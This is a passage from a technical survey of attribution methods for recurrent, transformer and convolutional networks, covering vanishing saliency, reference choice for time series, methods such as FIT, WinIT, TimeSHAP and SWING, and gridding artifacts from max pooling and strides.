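If the first input is 1 and all later ones are 0, the state goes to 0.76, then to 0.999, and stays there. If the first input is −1 instead, the state settles near −1. The first input alone therefore determines the output, however long the sequence. Once the state has settled, each Jacobian is about 0.0009, and after ten steps the gradient with respect to the first input is below $10^{-26}$. Gradient×input would therefore assign almost no contribution to the first input, even though it determines the output.

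DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference handles this case correctly. The reference state stays at 0, the actual state ends near 1, and the finite differences propagate the whole change back to the first input. Integrated gradients would in theory give the same result, but the output rises within roughly the first hundred-thousandth of the path, so a few hundred evenly spaced samples would miss the rise. The scores would then sum to about 0 instead of 1, and a conservation check would reveal the error.

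One can find out which situation applies by changing the early input substantially and running the network again. If the output changes, the small score was wrong. An unchanged output only weakly supports the score, because a later input may carry the same information.

### Vanishing saliency

The best-known study of faint early scores is by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their measure of importance, saliency, is the absolute value of the gradient. They argue that it must fade in an LSTM because, once the terms with weight matrices have died out, the Jacobian reduces to

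$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

The expression correctly depends on the forget gate, but multiplying it over many steps exaggerates the decay. The memory passes from step to step without going through the output gate, which acts on it only when the network reads the final state. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output gate of 0.5, the formula leaves less than $10^{-15}$ of the update after 50 steps, whereas the direct path leaves 0.61, which the output gate halves once at the end. An LSTM can therefore avoid vanishing saliency in principle, and the experiments test whether trained LSTMs do.

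Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each, filled with random noise. They added 1 to every value in a block of features and steps, the "box", for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. A classifier has to use the box to tell the classes apart, so a good saliency map should highlight it. Their overlap score compares the saliency with the absolute input at each position, and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The table shows accuracy and overlap for boxes at three locations.

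| Model | Early box, steps 0–30 | Middle box, steps 30–70 | Late box, steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling over time | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with mean pooling over time | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
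| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The early-box result for the standard LSTM proves little about saliency. Its accuracy of 53.4% on two classes is close to guessing, so the network had not learned to use the box, and a map that ignored the box was correct. The same is true of the bidirectional LSTM on the early and middle boxes. Its failure on the early box is surprising because the backward half processes that box last. The classifier probably took both halves' outputs at the final time step, where the backward half has processed only one input.

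The middle box is much stronger evidence. The LSTM was right 98.6% of the time there, so it must have retained information from the box through at least 30 steps of noise, yet the overlap was 0.000. A second measure, the distance between the saliency map and a map of the true box, was 1.003, compared with exactly 1 for a blank map.

The overlap score is an imperfect measure. Its denominator includes the noise outside the box, so even a perfect map would score well below 1, and it depends on the overall size of the gradients as well as their location. The network with max pooling was almost perfectly accurate everywhere, and pooling connected it directly to every step, but its overlap never exceeded 0.002, even for the late box. Max pooling passes gradients only to the step with the largest value in each component, so a low score may mean that the map is sparse. For the standard LSTM, the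 evidence that saliency fades over time is the contrast between the middle and late boxes, along with heat maps in which saliency is concentrated in the last few steps.

Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient, which they took to represent more complex methods because Ancona and colleagues had expressed several of those as modified gradients. This inference fails because the modifications replace the very slopes that are misleading in a saturated unit. A larger benchmark in 2020 covered more methods.

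### Giving the cell direct access to earlier inputs

The proposed remedy, input-cell attention, changes the network. At step $t$ the cell no longer receives only $x_t$. An attention module takes the matrix $X_t$ of all inputs so far and computes several sets of weights over the time steps, each adding up to 1:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of past and present inputs. In the experiments, the cell received the mean of these rows in place of $x_t$. At the last step, every input therefore has a path to the output that bypasses all earlier hidden states, so its gradient no longer depends entirely on the long product of Jacobians. When Ismail and colleagues applied the attention only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in the standard LSTM but still vanished eventually.

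With this change, the same gradient method found the early, middle and late boxes about equally well. This is good evidence that the recurrent path caused the faint maps, and it is useful to anyone who can still choose an architecture. However, the new network's maps do not explain the original LSTM, because the new network has different weights and may solve the task differently. When the box appeared at a different place in each example, the standard LSTM had an accuracy of 49.1% and the modified one 77.6%, and no map from the modified LSTM could show what the standard one had missed. Self-attention reached 100% on that dataset even though its maps looked worse, with an overlap score of 0.060 against the modified LSTM's 0.104.

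The brain-imaging study in the same paper comes closer to the original model. Ismail and colleagues used fMRI recordings from the Human Connectome Project, reduced to the activity of 360 brain regions, and trained networks to distinguish gambling from a memory task. Each sequence had 38 time steps from the task followed by 10 from a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so those last steps served as a control.

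The rest period made up about a fifth of the sequence but contained more than 70% of the inputs that the standard LSTM's gradient ranked in the top tenth. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs that input-cell attention ranked highest lowered the modified network's accuracy by 9.5% and the standard LSTM's by 6%. The standard LSTM therefore relied on earlier inputs that its own gradient ranked low.

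The gradient may still have measured sensitivity correctly. An LSTM can be most sensitive to small changes in its latest input, even when that input holds no useful information, because no later time steps dampen the effect. In that case, the mistake would be treating the derivative as a contribution.

### Long sequences in work from 2025 and 2026

Faint early scores also occur in networks without recurrence. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examined a transformer that predicted circulatory failure from 231 clinical measurements. A transformer connects time steps through attention. The records covered 2,016 steps of five minutes each. Gradient-based maps, including those from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, concentrated on the current step and were almost empty before it. They also changed considerably from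 one step to the next, although a patient's condition rarely changes that much in five minutes.

A long chain of recurrent Jacobians cannot be the cause here. The model may have relied on the latest measurements, in which case the empty maps were accurate. Yadav and Subbian consider the maps uninformative about how a crisis develops, but a map can accurately show what the model used without showing what a doctor would like to see. The maps also came from only two patients.

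Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, applied gradients to a GRU-based system that flags suspicious connections in a network of messages. They scored each of five earlier snapshots by the size of the gradient with respect to its hidden state, divided by the total for all five. Altering the highest-scoring snapshot had an average effect of 0.127, against 0.074 for a randomly chosen one. For the anomalies the system detected most confidently, the effects were 0.332 and 0.125.

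The gradient therefore carries some information about the past, at least over a short range. The evidence is a small sample of ten connections from each of four groups, with two random seeds. Dividing by the total hides any vanishing, since the five shares add up to 1 even if all the gradients are tiny. A hidden state also summarises everything before it, so when one snapshot scores high, the decisive event may have happened earlier.

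Liu and colleagues trace the individual events instead. In their temporal graph networks, an update to one user's memory depends on its old value, the other user's memory and the event between them. Their version of LRP divides the relevance among all three and repeats this for each earlier update, so the trace branches as it goes back in time. An old event can still receive a tiny share when its terms in the updates were small, regardless of the local slope.

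Not every recent comparison finds a bias towards the end of the sequence. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) reports that, in systems that recommend the next item from a user's history, the importance faithful methods assigned across time steps reflected the task rather than recency. One of its models, BERT4Rec, is a transformer, so the finding may not extend to recurrent networks.

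The unrolled sum is being used again, now for state-space models. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to attribute video classifications. There too, the sum is exact only once the input-dependent coefficients are fixed.

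## References, missing inputs and the moment at which an input matters

Changing an early input and rerunning the network can show whether a small score is wrong, but it requires choosing a replacement for that input. In a sequence, the replacement also changes every later hidden state, and removing a step shifts later inputs to earlier positions.

### Ways to remove a time step

The linear recurrence from the section on weight sharing, $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + 2x_t$, is enough to show the problem. For the inputs $(4, 1, 3)$ its output is 9. The contribution of the second input depends on how one removes it:

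| Treatment of the second input | Sequence | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 4, 0, 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Delete the step | 4, 3 | 10 | −1 |
| Carry the previous value forward | 4, 4, 3 | 12 | −3 |
| Draw from other sequences, where the mean is 1.5 | 4, 1.5, 3 on average | 9.5 on average | −0.5 |
| Shuffle the whole sequence | all six orders | 9.33 on average | −1.67 |

Zeroing the second input removes its term, which is 1. Deleting the step also removes that term, but the first input then decays one time fewer, so its term doubles from 2 to 4 and the output rises. Zeroing compares the sequence with one in which the step occurred but contributed nothing, whereas the comparison for deletion is a sequence without that step. Deletion is often natural for text, where the shorter sentence may still make sense, but with measurements taken every five minutes it also removes five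 minutes from the timeline.

A shuffled reference contains the input's values in a different order, so the total contribution measures how much the order changes the output. If a network only counts words, shuffling leaves its output unchanged and the contributions add up to zero, even though the words determine the output.

Zero is not always neutral either. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a common format for hospital data in which a laboratory result is a normalised number, a missing result is 0, and a separate indicator records whether anyone did the test. Setting only the number to zero represents an ordinary result. Setting the indicator to zero as well represents a test that nobody ordered, which is a different comparison because doctors order more tests when they are worried.

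Some replacements also create sequences unlike any in the training data, as probably happened when occlusion failed on the subtraction task. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured this for an LSTM on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They used a generative model to score how far the altered sequences were from realistic ones, and got 0.840 for zeros, 0.222 for feature averages and 0.093 for values carried forward. Zeros also changed the predictions about twice as much as the other two. This may be partly because the network reacts to unfamiliar input, but carrying a value forward also changes the data less, and not at all if the value was stable.

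Even a realistic replacement may leave the information in place. If a patient has a fever at noon and at one o'clock, replacing only the noon reading removes little information. Leung, Rooke and colleagues point out in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) that replacing all later readings as well solves this but favours methods that select early inputs, because each early selection removes more data. One of their alternatives stops replacing once the feature's value has changed by a set number of standard deviations.

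### One reference for the sequence or one for each step

Integrated gradients usually starts from one reference for the whole sequence and moves all inputs at the same time towards their actual values. Halfway along the path, every word of a sentence is a mixture of itself and the reference. Enguehard (2023) objects in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that such a sentence may have no clear meaning or a different meaning from the original.

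His method changes one word at a time. For word $i$, the reference $\bar{x}^i$ is the original sentence with only that word replaced by the mask token, a placeholder that some language models learn to fill in during training. The word then moves in a straight line from the mask token to its actual value while all the others stay fixed. With $x_{ij}$ the $j$-th component of the word's vector:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

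The word's score is the sum over its components, which Enguehard then scales by the overall size of the scores. Conservation holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of replacing the word with the mask token. Before scaling, a word's score therefore equals its occlusion score, apart from numerical error in the integral. The integral also divides that score among the components of the word vector, but few users look at these component scores. Someone who wants only word scores can get them from one additional forward pass per word, without gradients.

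The word scores do not generally add up to the change in output from a fully masked sentence. Two small functions show why. In both, the output rises from 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. The third row of the table uses random masks, which the next method relies on.

| Inputs that move along the path | Both inputs needed: $x_1 x_2$ | Either input enough: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ |
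|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| One at a time | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Random selection, each with probability ½ | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Replacing one input at a time with its reference value counts the joint effect of two inputs twice when the network needs both, and misses it when either is enough. For example, in a review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", each word could score near zero because the other is enough for a negative prediction.

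Enguehard tested Sequential Integrated Gradients on three related language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and three sets of film reviews. The tests masked the top or bottom 20% of words and measured how the prediction changed. The method had the best result in 23 of 27 comparisons. For BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, masking the top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.392 with Sequential Integrated Gradients and by 0.345 with integrated gradients. Enguehard did not include occlusion, which should perform about the same.

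The choice of reference token often made more difference than the choice of path. With DistilBERT on the same reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.251 with the padding token, which only fills up short inputs, and 0.445 with the mask token. Using a path that changed one word at a time raised the score only to 0.473. The token also affected how integrated gradients compared with the method in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), whose path runs through points close to actual words. That method scored higher than ordinary integrated gradients with the padding token, 0.310 to 0.251, but lower with the mask token, 0.384 to 0.445.

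Sequential Integrated Gradients needs a separate path for each word, so a 25-word sentence takes 25 times as long with the same number of points per path. Enguehard found that 10 points per word gave better results than 250 points for the whole sentence. For 2,000 longer reviews, the calculation took about five days with BERT on one graphics processor. None of the models tested is recurrent, although the method applies to any sequence model.

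### TIMING

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that when integrated gradients scales a whole time series down to zero, the relations between its values stay the same, so the method does not measure the effect of breaking a pattern. TIMING therefore keeps part of the series at its actual values and scales down the rest.

A random mask $M$ contains a 1 for each value that moves and a 0 for each value that stays fixed. The path starts at the series with the moving values set to zero and ends at the actual series:

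$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

By default, the mask consists of segments of 10 to 48 consecutive steps, so whole stretches of the series stay intact. A value's score is its integrated gradient, averaged over the masks in which the value changes. Computing a full path for every mask would be slow, so TIMING draws a new mask at each point of a single path. This takes about 0.04 seconds per example.

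For any one mask, the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the moving values at zero. Averaging breaks this equality, called conservation, because each value's contributions are averaged over a different set of masks. Jang and colleagues prove that conservation does not hold in general. In the last row of the table above, which uses independent masks, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, although the output changed by 1 in both cases. The scores are therefore suitable for ranking inputs but not for dividing the output among them.

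Jang and colleagues also criticise the usual test, which removes the top-ranked inputs all at once and measures the change in the prediction. Suppose four inputs of an additive model contribute 0.3, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. A method that correctly ranks the first two inputs highest scores 0, because removing both leaves the output unchanged, while a method that ranks the two weakest inputs highest scores 0.1.

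Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the inputs one by one and adds up the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked values. In the example, the correct ranking now gets 0.6 and the poor one 0.1. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked values in the same way, so a lower result is better.

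An experiment on MIMIC-III shows that cancellation matters in practice. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated-gradients scores once by absolute size and once by signed value, with the most positive first. Removing the top 10% of inputs left 97.4% of predicted classes unchanged under the absolute ranking and 85.5% under the signed ranking. The signed ranking beat several recent methods on the usual test, but it did worse than the absolute ranking on CPD (0.248 against 0.342).

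The new measure also has a weakness, because it counts every fluctuation along the way, including erratic reactions to unrealistic sequences. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating positive and negative inputs can inflate the measure.

When zeros replaced 50 removed values in the input to a GRU that predicted deaths in intensive care, TIMING had a CPD of 0.366, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.204 for Extrmask, the best of the methods based on learned masks. TIMING's advantage over integrated gradients is modest, since both had standard errors of 0.021. The gap was smaller when averages replaced the removed values (0.177 against 0.172), but much larger on a dataset of boiler measurements (1.578 against 0.752). These results support gradient methods with signed scores more strongly than TIMING's random segments.

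### Models that predict at every step

Many recurrent networks update their prediction whenever new data arrive, so an input contributes differently to each prediction. If the linear recurrence outputs its state after every step, the contributions with a zero reference are as follows.

| Prediction after | First input, 4 | Second input, 1 | Third input, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | – | – | 8 |
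| Step 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A full explanation of $T$ predictions from $D$ features contains $D\,T(T+1)/2$ numbers. For 48 hourly predictions from 28 measurements, that is almost 33,000. Four methods from 2020 and 2021 reduce this total in different ways.

**FIT.** Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, score only the effect of a new observation on the prediction at the same step. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probabilities after step $t$, and $p_t^S$ the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known at that step, along with the complete past. The score is

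$$I(S, t) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_t^S)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the total shift in the prediction, and the second is the part that $S$ leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 10% to 50%. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 40%, blood pressure scores 0.511 − 0.020 ≈ 0.49. If the heart rate alone would have lowered the risk to 5%, it scores −0.32. A negative score means the feature alone moves the prediction further from its final value. Both rises and falls in risk can produce positive scores. The scores of separate features need not add up to the total shift.

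To calculate $p_t^S$, FIT trains a second recurrent network that generates plausible values for the unknown features. It draws several samples for each feature and step, runs the model on each and averages the results. On intensive-care data, removing the 50 observations with the highest FIT scores reduced a mortality model's AUROC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next-best method. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. On a model that predicted treatments, the reduction with FIT was only 0.050, smaller than with five other methods, the best of which reached 0.072.

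**WinIT.** FIT cannot detect an input whose effect comes later. Leung and colleagues designed WinIT for such delays. They first measure $i(S)_a^b$, the change in the prediction at step $b$ when feature $S$ is unknown from step $a$ to step $b$ and a generator fills in the gap from earlier values. The importance of the observation at step $a$ is then a difference:

$$I(S, a, b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

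For $a = b$, only the first term remains. Suppose a fever starts at one o'clock and persists, and that it raises the risk predicted at three o'clock by 0.4. If the readings from two o'clock onwards are unknown, the generator uses the fever at one to fill in more fever, so the prediction hardly changes. If the reading at one is unknown too, the generator fills in a normal temperature, and the risk falls by 0.4. WinIT therefore assigns 0.4 to the reading at one o'clock and zero to the others. Because neighbouring terms cancel, a feature's scores for one prediction add up to the effect of hiding that feature for the whole window. WinIT then averages each observation's scores over the predictions in the window.

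The method requires many model runs, because it draws several samples for each feature, step and delay within the window, which was 10 steps long in the simulations. The generator must also forecast further ahead than in FIT.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced Dynamask in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. It learns importance scores by optimising a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature and step. Where the number is low, Dynamask replaces the value with a smoothed version of the series, such as the moving average of earlier values used in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024). The optimisation hides as much as possible while keeping the predictions close to the originals, and must be repeated for each series. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*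 (2023), which introduced Extrmask, learns the replacement values as well as the mask.

With this objective, the mask can give a score of zero to two inputs that contribute 0.3 and −0.3, because hiding both leaves the prediction unchanged. Jang and colleagues observed that mask-based methods tended to give no importance to inputs that counted against the prediction.

Comparisons of these methods disagree widely. The first three columns of the table are from Leung and colleagues, who used simulated data with known important inputs. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 when every important input ranks above every unimportant one. The fourth column shows the CPD from Jang and colleagues for 50 values replaced by zeros. The fifth shows the CPD from Kim and colleagues, multiplied by 1,000, for changes between predictions with values carried forward.

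| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | Change of state | CPD, mortality, zeros | CPD, changes, carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 | 0.342 | 13.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 | 0.142 | 13.6 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.015 | 3.4 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 | 0.020 | 19.6 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.052 | 11.7 |

The delayed spike confirms that FIT misses late effects and WinIT finds them. The gradient methods score low on the third dataset partly because of how it defines importance. One feature determines the label at every step until a hidden state changes, and then a different feature does, but only the step of the change counts as important. A method that credits the active feature at every step therefore scores poorly, even though it correctly identifies what produces the label.

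WinIT ranks near the bottom in the fourth column and first in the fifth. The two studies used different networks, tasks and replacements, and one explained predictions while the other explained changes, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. Still, the reversal means that a ranking of methods under one definition of a missing input may not hold under another.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) approximates Shapley values with KernelSHAP, a procedure from Lundberg and Lee that runs the model on many subsets of the inputs and fits a linear model to the results. It computes these values for features over the whole sequence, for events with all their features, and for cells, each of which is one feature at one event.

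A sequence of 100 events has about $10^{30}$ subsets. TimeSHAP reduces this number by treating the old events as a single group, so ten recent events and the group have only 2,048 subsets. Grouping loses little information if the old events have little effect, but the group's total can also be small because two large contributions of opposite sign cancel.

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. In sequences that the network flagged as fraud, older events contributed so little that the researchers could drop all but the latest 10%. The most recent event accounted for 41% of the score on average, so an explanation based on that event alone would have missed more than half of the score. TimeSHAP also assigned a high contribution to the client's age, and Bento and colleagues then confirmed that the network raised more false alarms for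 older clients.

TimeSHAP explains one prediction at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to models that predict at every step, repeating the calculation for each prediction with the data available at that point.

### Explaining the change between two predictions

A doctor who receives an alert often wants to know why the risk has changed since the last visit. Suppose the risk rose from 10% to 90% and has now fallen to 70%. An explanation of the 70% will mostly list reasons for a high risk, although the patient is improving and the doctor wants to know why.

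The simplest approach attributes the whole change in the prediction to the latest input. *RUDDER* describes this for a network that predicts the same final reward at every step, so each change is a revision of the forecast. The changes add up to the final prediction minus the initial one. However, the new input's score includes the decay of earlier inputs, as it does with the plain change in the state that Du and colleagues tested. In the linear recurrence, the second input gets −2 even though it added 2. Hardt and colleagues add that such differences are noisy. They trained a model with a penalty on large changes between successive predictions, which made the risk curve smoother, but the scores then explain a different model.

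Their other proposal is a version of integrated gradients whose reference matches the patient's record up to the doctor's last visit and then repeats the last value. Suppose that a patient's temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 degrees Fahrenheit at noon, 1, 2 and 3 p.m., and that the doctor last visited at 1:30. The reference is then 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Because it has readings at the same times as the actual record, the contributions measure the effect of the new values and not of the decision to take new readings.

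These contributions do not add up to the change in risk. In the recurrence, the output rises from 6 to 9 at the third step. With the third input frozen at 1, the output would have been 5, so the frozen reference assigns 4 to the new value. The remaining −1 is the drop from 6 to 5 that would have occurred without new information. Leaving it out may be useful for a doctor, but an exact account of the change must include it.

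Kim and colleagues provide such an account for models that read a fixed window of recent data. They define a new function, the prediction at the later time minus the prediction at the earlier time, and apply an ordinary attribution method to it. For integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or Shapley values with a fixed reference, the result is the difference between the two sets of contributions, and it has three parts. Suppose that the recurrence sees only the latest two inputs and starts from zero each time. Its output is 6 for the inputs $(4, 1)$ and 7 for $(1, 3)$:

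| Part of the change | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| New input, 3 | 6 | +6 |
| Input in both windows, 1 | 1 − 2 | −1 |
| Input that left the window, 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 7 − 6 | +1 |

They also propose a method, SWING, which replaces the zero reference with real data. Its path starts from an earlier window of the same series and passes through each window in between. If the two predictions had different starting windows, the outputs for those windows would not cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. SWING therefore calculates the contributions to both predictions from each of two starting windows and averages the results, which restores conservation.

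On an LSTM that predicted the deterioration of intensive-care patients, SWING had a CPD of 23.9, compared with 19.6 for WinIT and 13.4 for integrated gradients. It also had the best CPP, 17.8, and the next best was 29.2. It took 0.35 seconds per example. The test somewhat favours SWING, because it replaces a value with the preceding one, as SWING's usual starting window does at every position. When the two predictions were 24 steps apart, a version of integrated gradients without the historical references and path had a higher CPD than SWING, 45.8 to 41.1, but a worse CPP.

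Other recent work uses Shapley values for the same purpose. *DeltaSHAP* (2025) attributes the difference between consecutive predictions and gives the direction of each contribution in real time. Two other methods deal with survival models, which predict the probability of an event such as death over time and update it with each hospital visit. *DynSurvX* (2026) first treats each measurement's entire history as one feature, then calculates contributions for time intervals within those histories, which takes less computation than recalculating everything at each visit. *DynSHAP* (2026) tested an estimator that accounts for dependence over time. In simulations, it recovered time-dependent features better than simpler estimators for only one of two survival models.

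## Pooling, strides and normalisation in convolutional networks

A plain convolutional network has no gates and carries no state forward, so it avoids most of the problems described in the last three sections. The rules for weighted sums apply unchanged to its convolutions and to average pooling. The difficulties come from max pooling, strides and batch normalisation.

### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer has a derivative of 1 for the largest value in each window and 0 for the others, so gradient×input attributes the output only to the largest value. For the window (5, 4.9) with a zero reference, the contributions are 5 and 0. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the first value remains larger along the straight path from zero. LRP normally uses a winner-take-all rule too, according to Samek and colleagues.

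These contributions add up to the output, but they are unstable. If the second value rises to 5.1, all the credit moves from the first value to the second. They are also a poor measure of how much the output depends on each value, since removing the first value from the original window lowers the maximum by only 0.1.

The Shapley value splits the credit almost evenly between 5 and 4.9. The 5 raises the maximum by 5 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 2.55. The 4.9 raises the maximum by 4.9 or by nothing, so it gets 2.45. The contributions in larger windows are also easy to calculate if the reference is zero and no value is negative. In the window (5, 4.9, 1, 0), three values are at least 1, so they share the first unit equally. The two largest share the next 3.9 units, and the largest gets the last 0.1. The contributions are 2.38, 2.28, 0.33 and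 0.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives the same split for two inputs if the maximum is written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The ReLU's inputs are +5 and −4.9, and their average effects are 2.55 and −2.45. Adding the direct term of 4.9 leaves the second input with 2.45. For a window of four, the formula has to be applied in pairs, and the result depends on the pairing. With the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, the two 1s that are paired together get a quarter each and the third 1 gets a half, although all three are equal. RevealCancel therefore does not fully answer the question about max operations that the DeepLIFT paper left open.

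In the first pooling layer, the two largest inputs are neighbouring pixels, so the choice of rule hardly changes the attribution map. After four 2×2 pooling layers, neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, so the choice matters more. It matters most when a network takes the maximum over a whole input. If a DNA sequence contains two copies of a binding pattern that score 5 and 4.9, a winner-take-all map shows only one of them. The map correctly shows which copy set the output, but a biologist looking for binding sites would want to see both.

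### When the reference has a different winner

In DeepLIFT, the largest value in a max-pooling window may be in a different position in the reference run than in the actual run. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the reference then gives contributions that don't add up to the change in the maximum. For example, if the reference window is (3, 1) and the actual window is (2, 5), the maximum rises by 2, but the second input rises by 4, so this method assigns it a contribution of 4.

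DeepSHAP attributes the whole change in the maximum to one input: the one with the largest value in the actual input if the maximum rises, or in the reference if it falls. In the example, the second input gets a multiplier of 2/4 and a contribution of 2. The multiplier is always defined, because an input that raises the maximum must itself have risen by at least as much.

| Reference and actual window | Change in maximum | Gradient × difference | DeepSHAP | Shapley value |
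|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (5, 4.9) | +5 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2.55, 2.45 |
| (3, 1) and (2, 5) | +2 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| (3, 1) and (0, 2) | −1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1.5, 0.5 |

In the last row, the gradient gives the wrong sign because it counts the rise in the input that is now the maximum but leaves out the larger fall in the other input. DeepSHAP gives the correct total but still assigns zero to one of the two inputs. Lundberg and Lee had proposed a rule for the maximum based on Shapley values, but it does not scale well, according to the README of the DeepLIFT code.

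The problem does not arise when all values in a reference window are equal. An all-zero image meets this condition in every layer except near the borders, because a shared filter returns the same value at every position of a uniform image. The shuffled sequences that geneticists use as references do not meet it. DeepLIFT's developers write in the README that the resulting error has not been a salient problem for them, so it may often be small.

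The tangermeme tutorial warns that a library can lack rules for built-in layers as well as custom ones like the earlier example. Registering a layer without a rule does not always work, because the standard rule divides each output's change by the change in the corresponding input. This rule failed on a layer that turned 1,000 values into one. Pooling also returns fewer values than it receives, so a custom pooling layer needs its own rule.

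A conservation check can also report an error when the underlying calculation is correct. For another output of the tutorial's GATA2 network, Captum's built-in check reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 because it ran after a correction for the way the network encodes DNA letters, and that correction changes the total. Without the correction, the discrepancies were below one millionth.

### How strides produce grid patterns

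A stride greater than 1 makes a filter skip positions, which can give neighbouring pixels different amounts of influence. Take a filter with three weights of 1, move it two steps at a time over seven inputs, and add up the results. The windows cover inputs 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. The third and fifth inputs each belong to two windows and the others to only one, so the gradient is

$$(1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1)$$

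In two dimensions, the row and column effects multiply, so interior pixels get gradients of 4, 2 or 1 in a regular grid. The grid appears even if the image is uniform. A filter of width 4 would cover every interior input twice, but a grid would still appear unless the weights at alternate positions had the same sum.

Max pooling produces a similar pattern for a different reason. With 2×2 windows, it sends the whole gradient to one position in each window and none to the other three. Average pooling sends a quarter of the gradient to each position.

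In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into smooth components (low frequencies) and components that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). In the image classifier ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer on the way back to the image. An untrained copy of the network had a similar profile, which suggests that the effect comes from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect considerably.

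They also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in VGG16, an older classifier. Strides of 2 and 4 added about the same amount of high-frequency content, and a stride of 1 added less. Skipping positions is therefore part of the cause, separate from max-pooling's selection of the largest value.

The gradient is still correct. In the seven-input example, the third input does affect the output twice as much as the second. But the pattern depends on where the pixel lies on the network's grid, not on the object in the picture.

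### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues remove the pattern with FORGrad, which computes the gradient, filters out all frequencies above a cut-off, and passes the smoothed gradient to the attribution method. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method by testing a range of values on 1,280 images. For gradient×input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image; a cut-off of 224 means no filtering.

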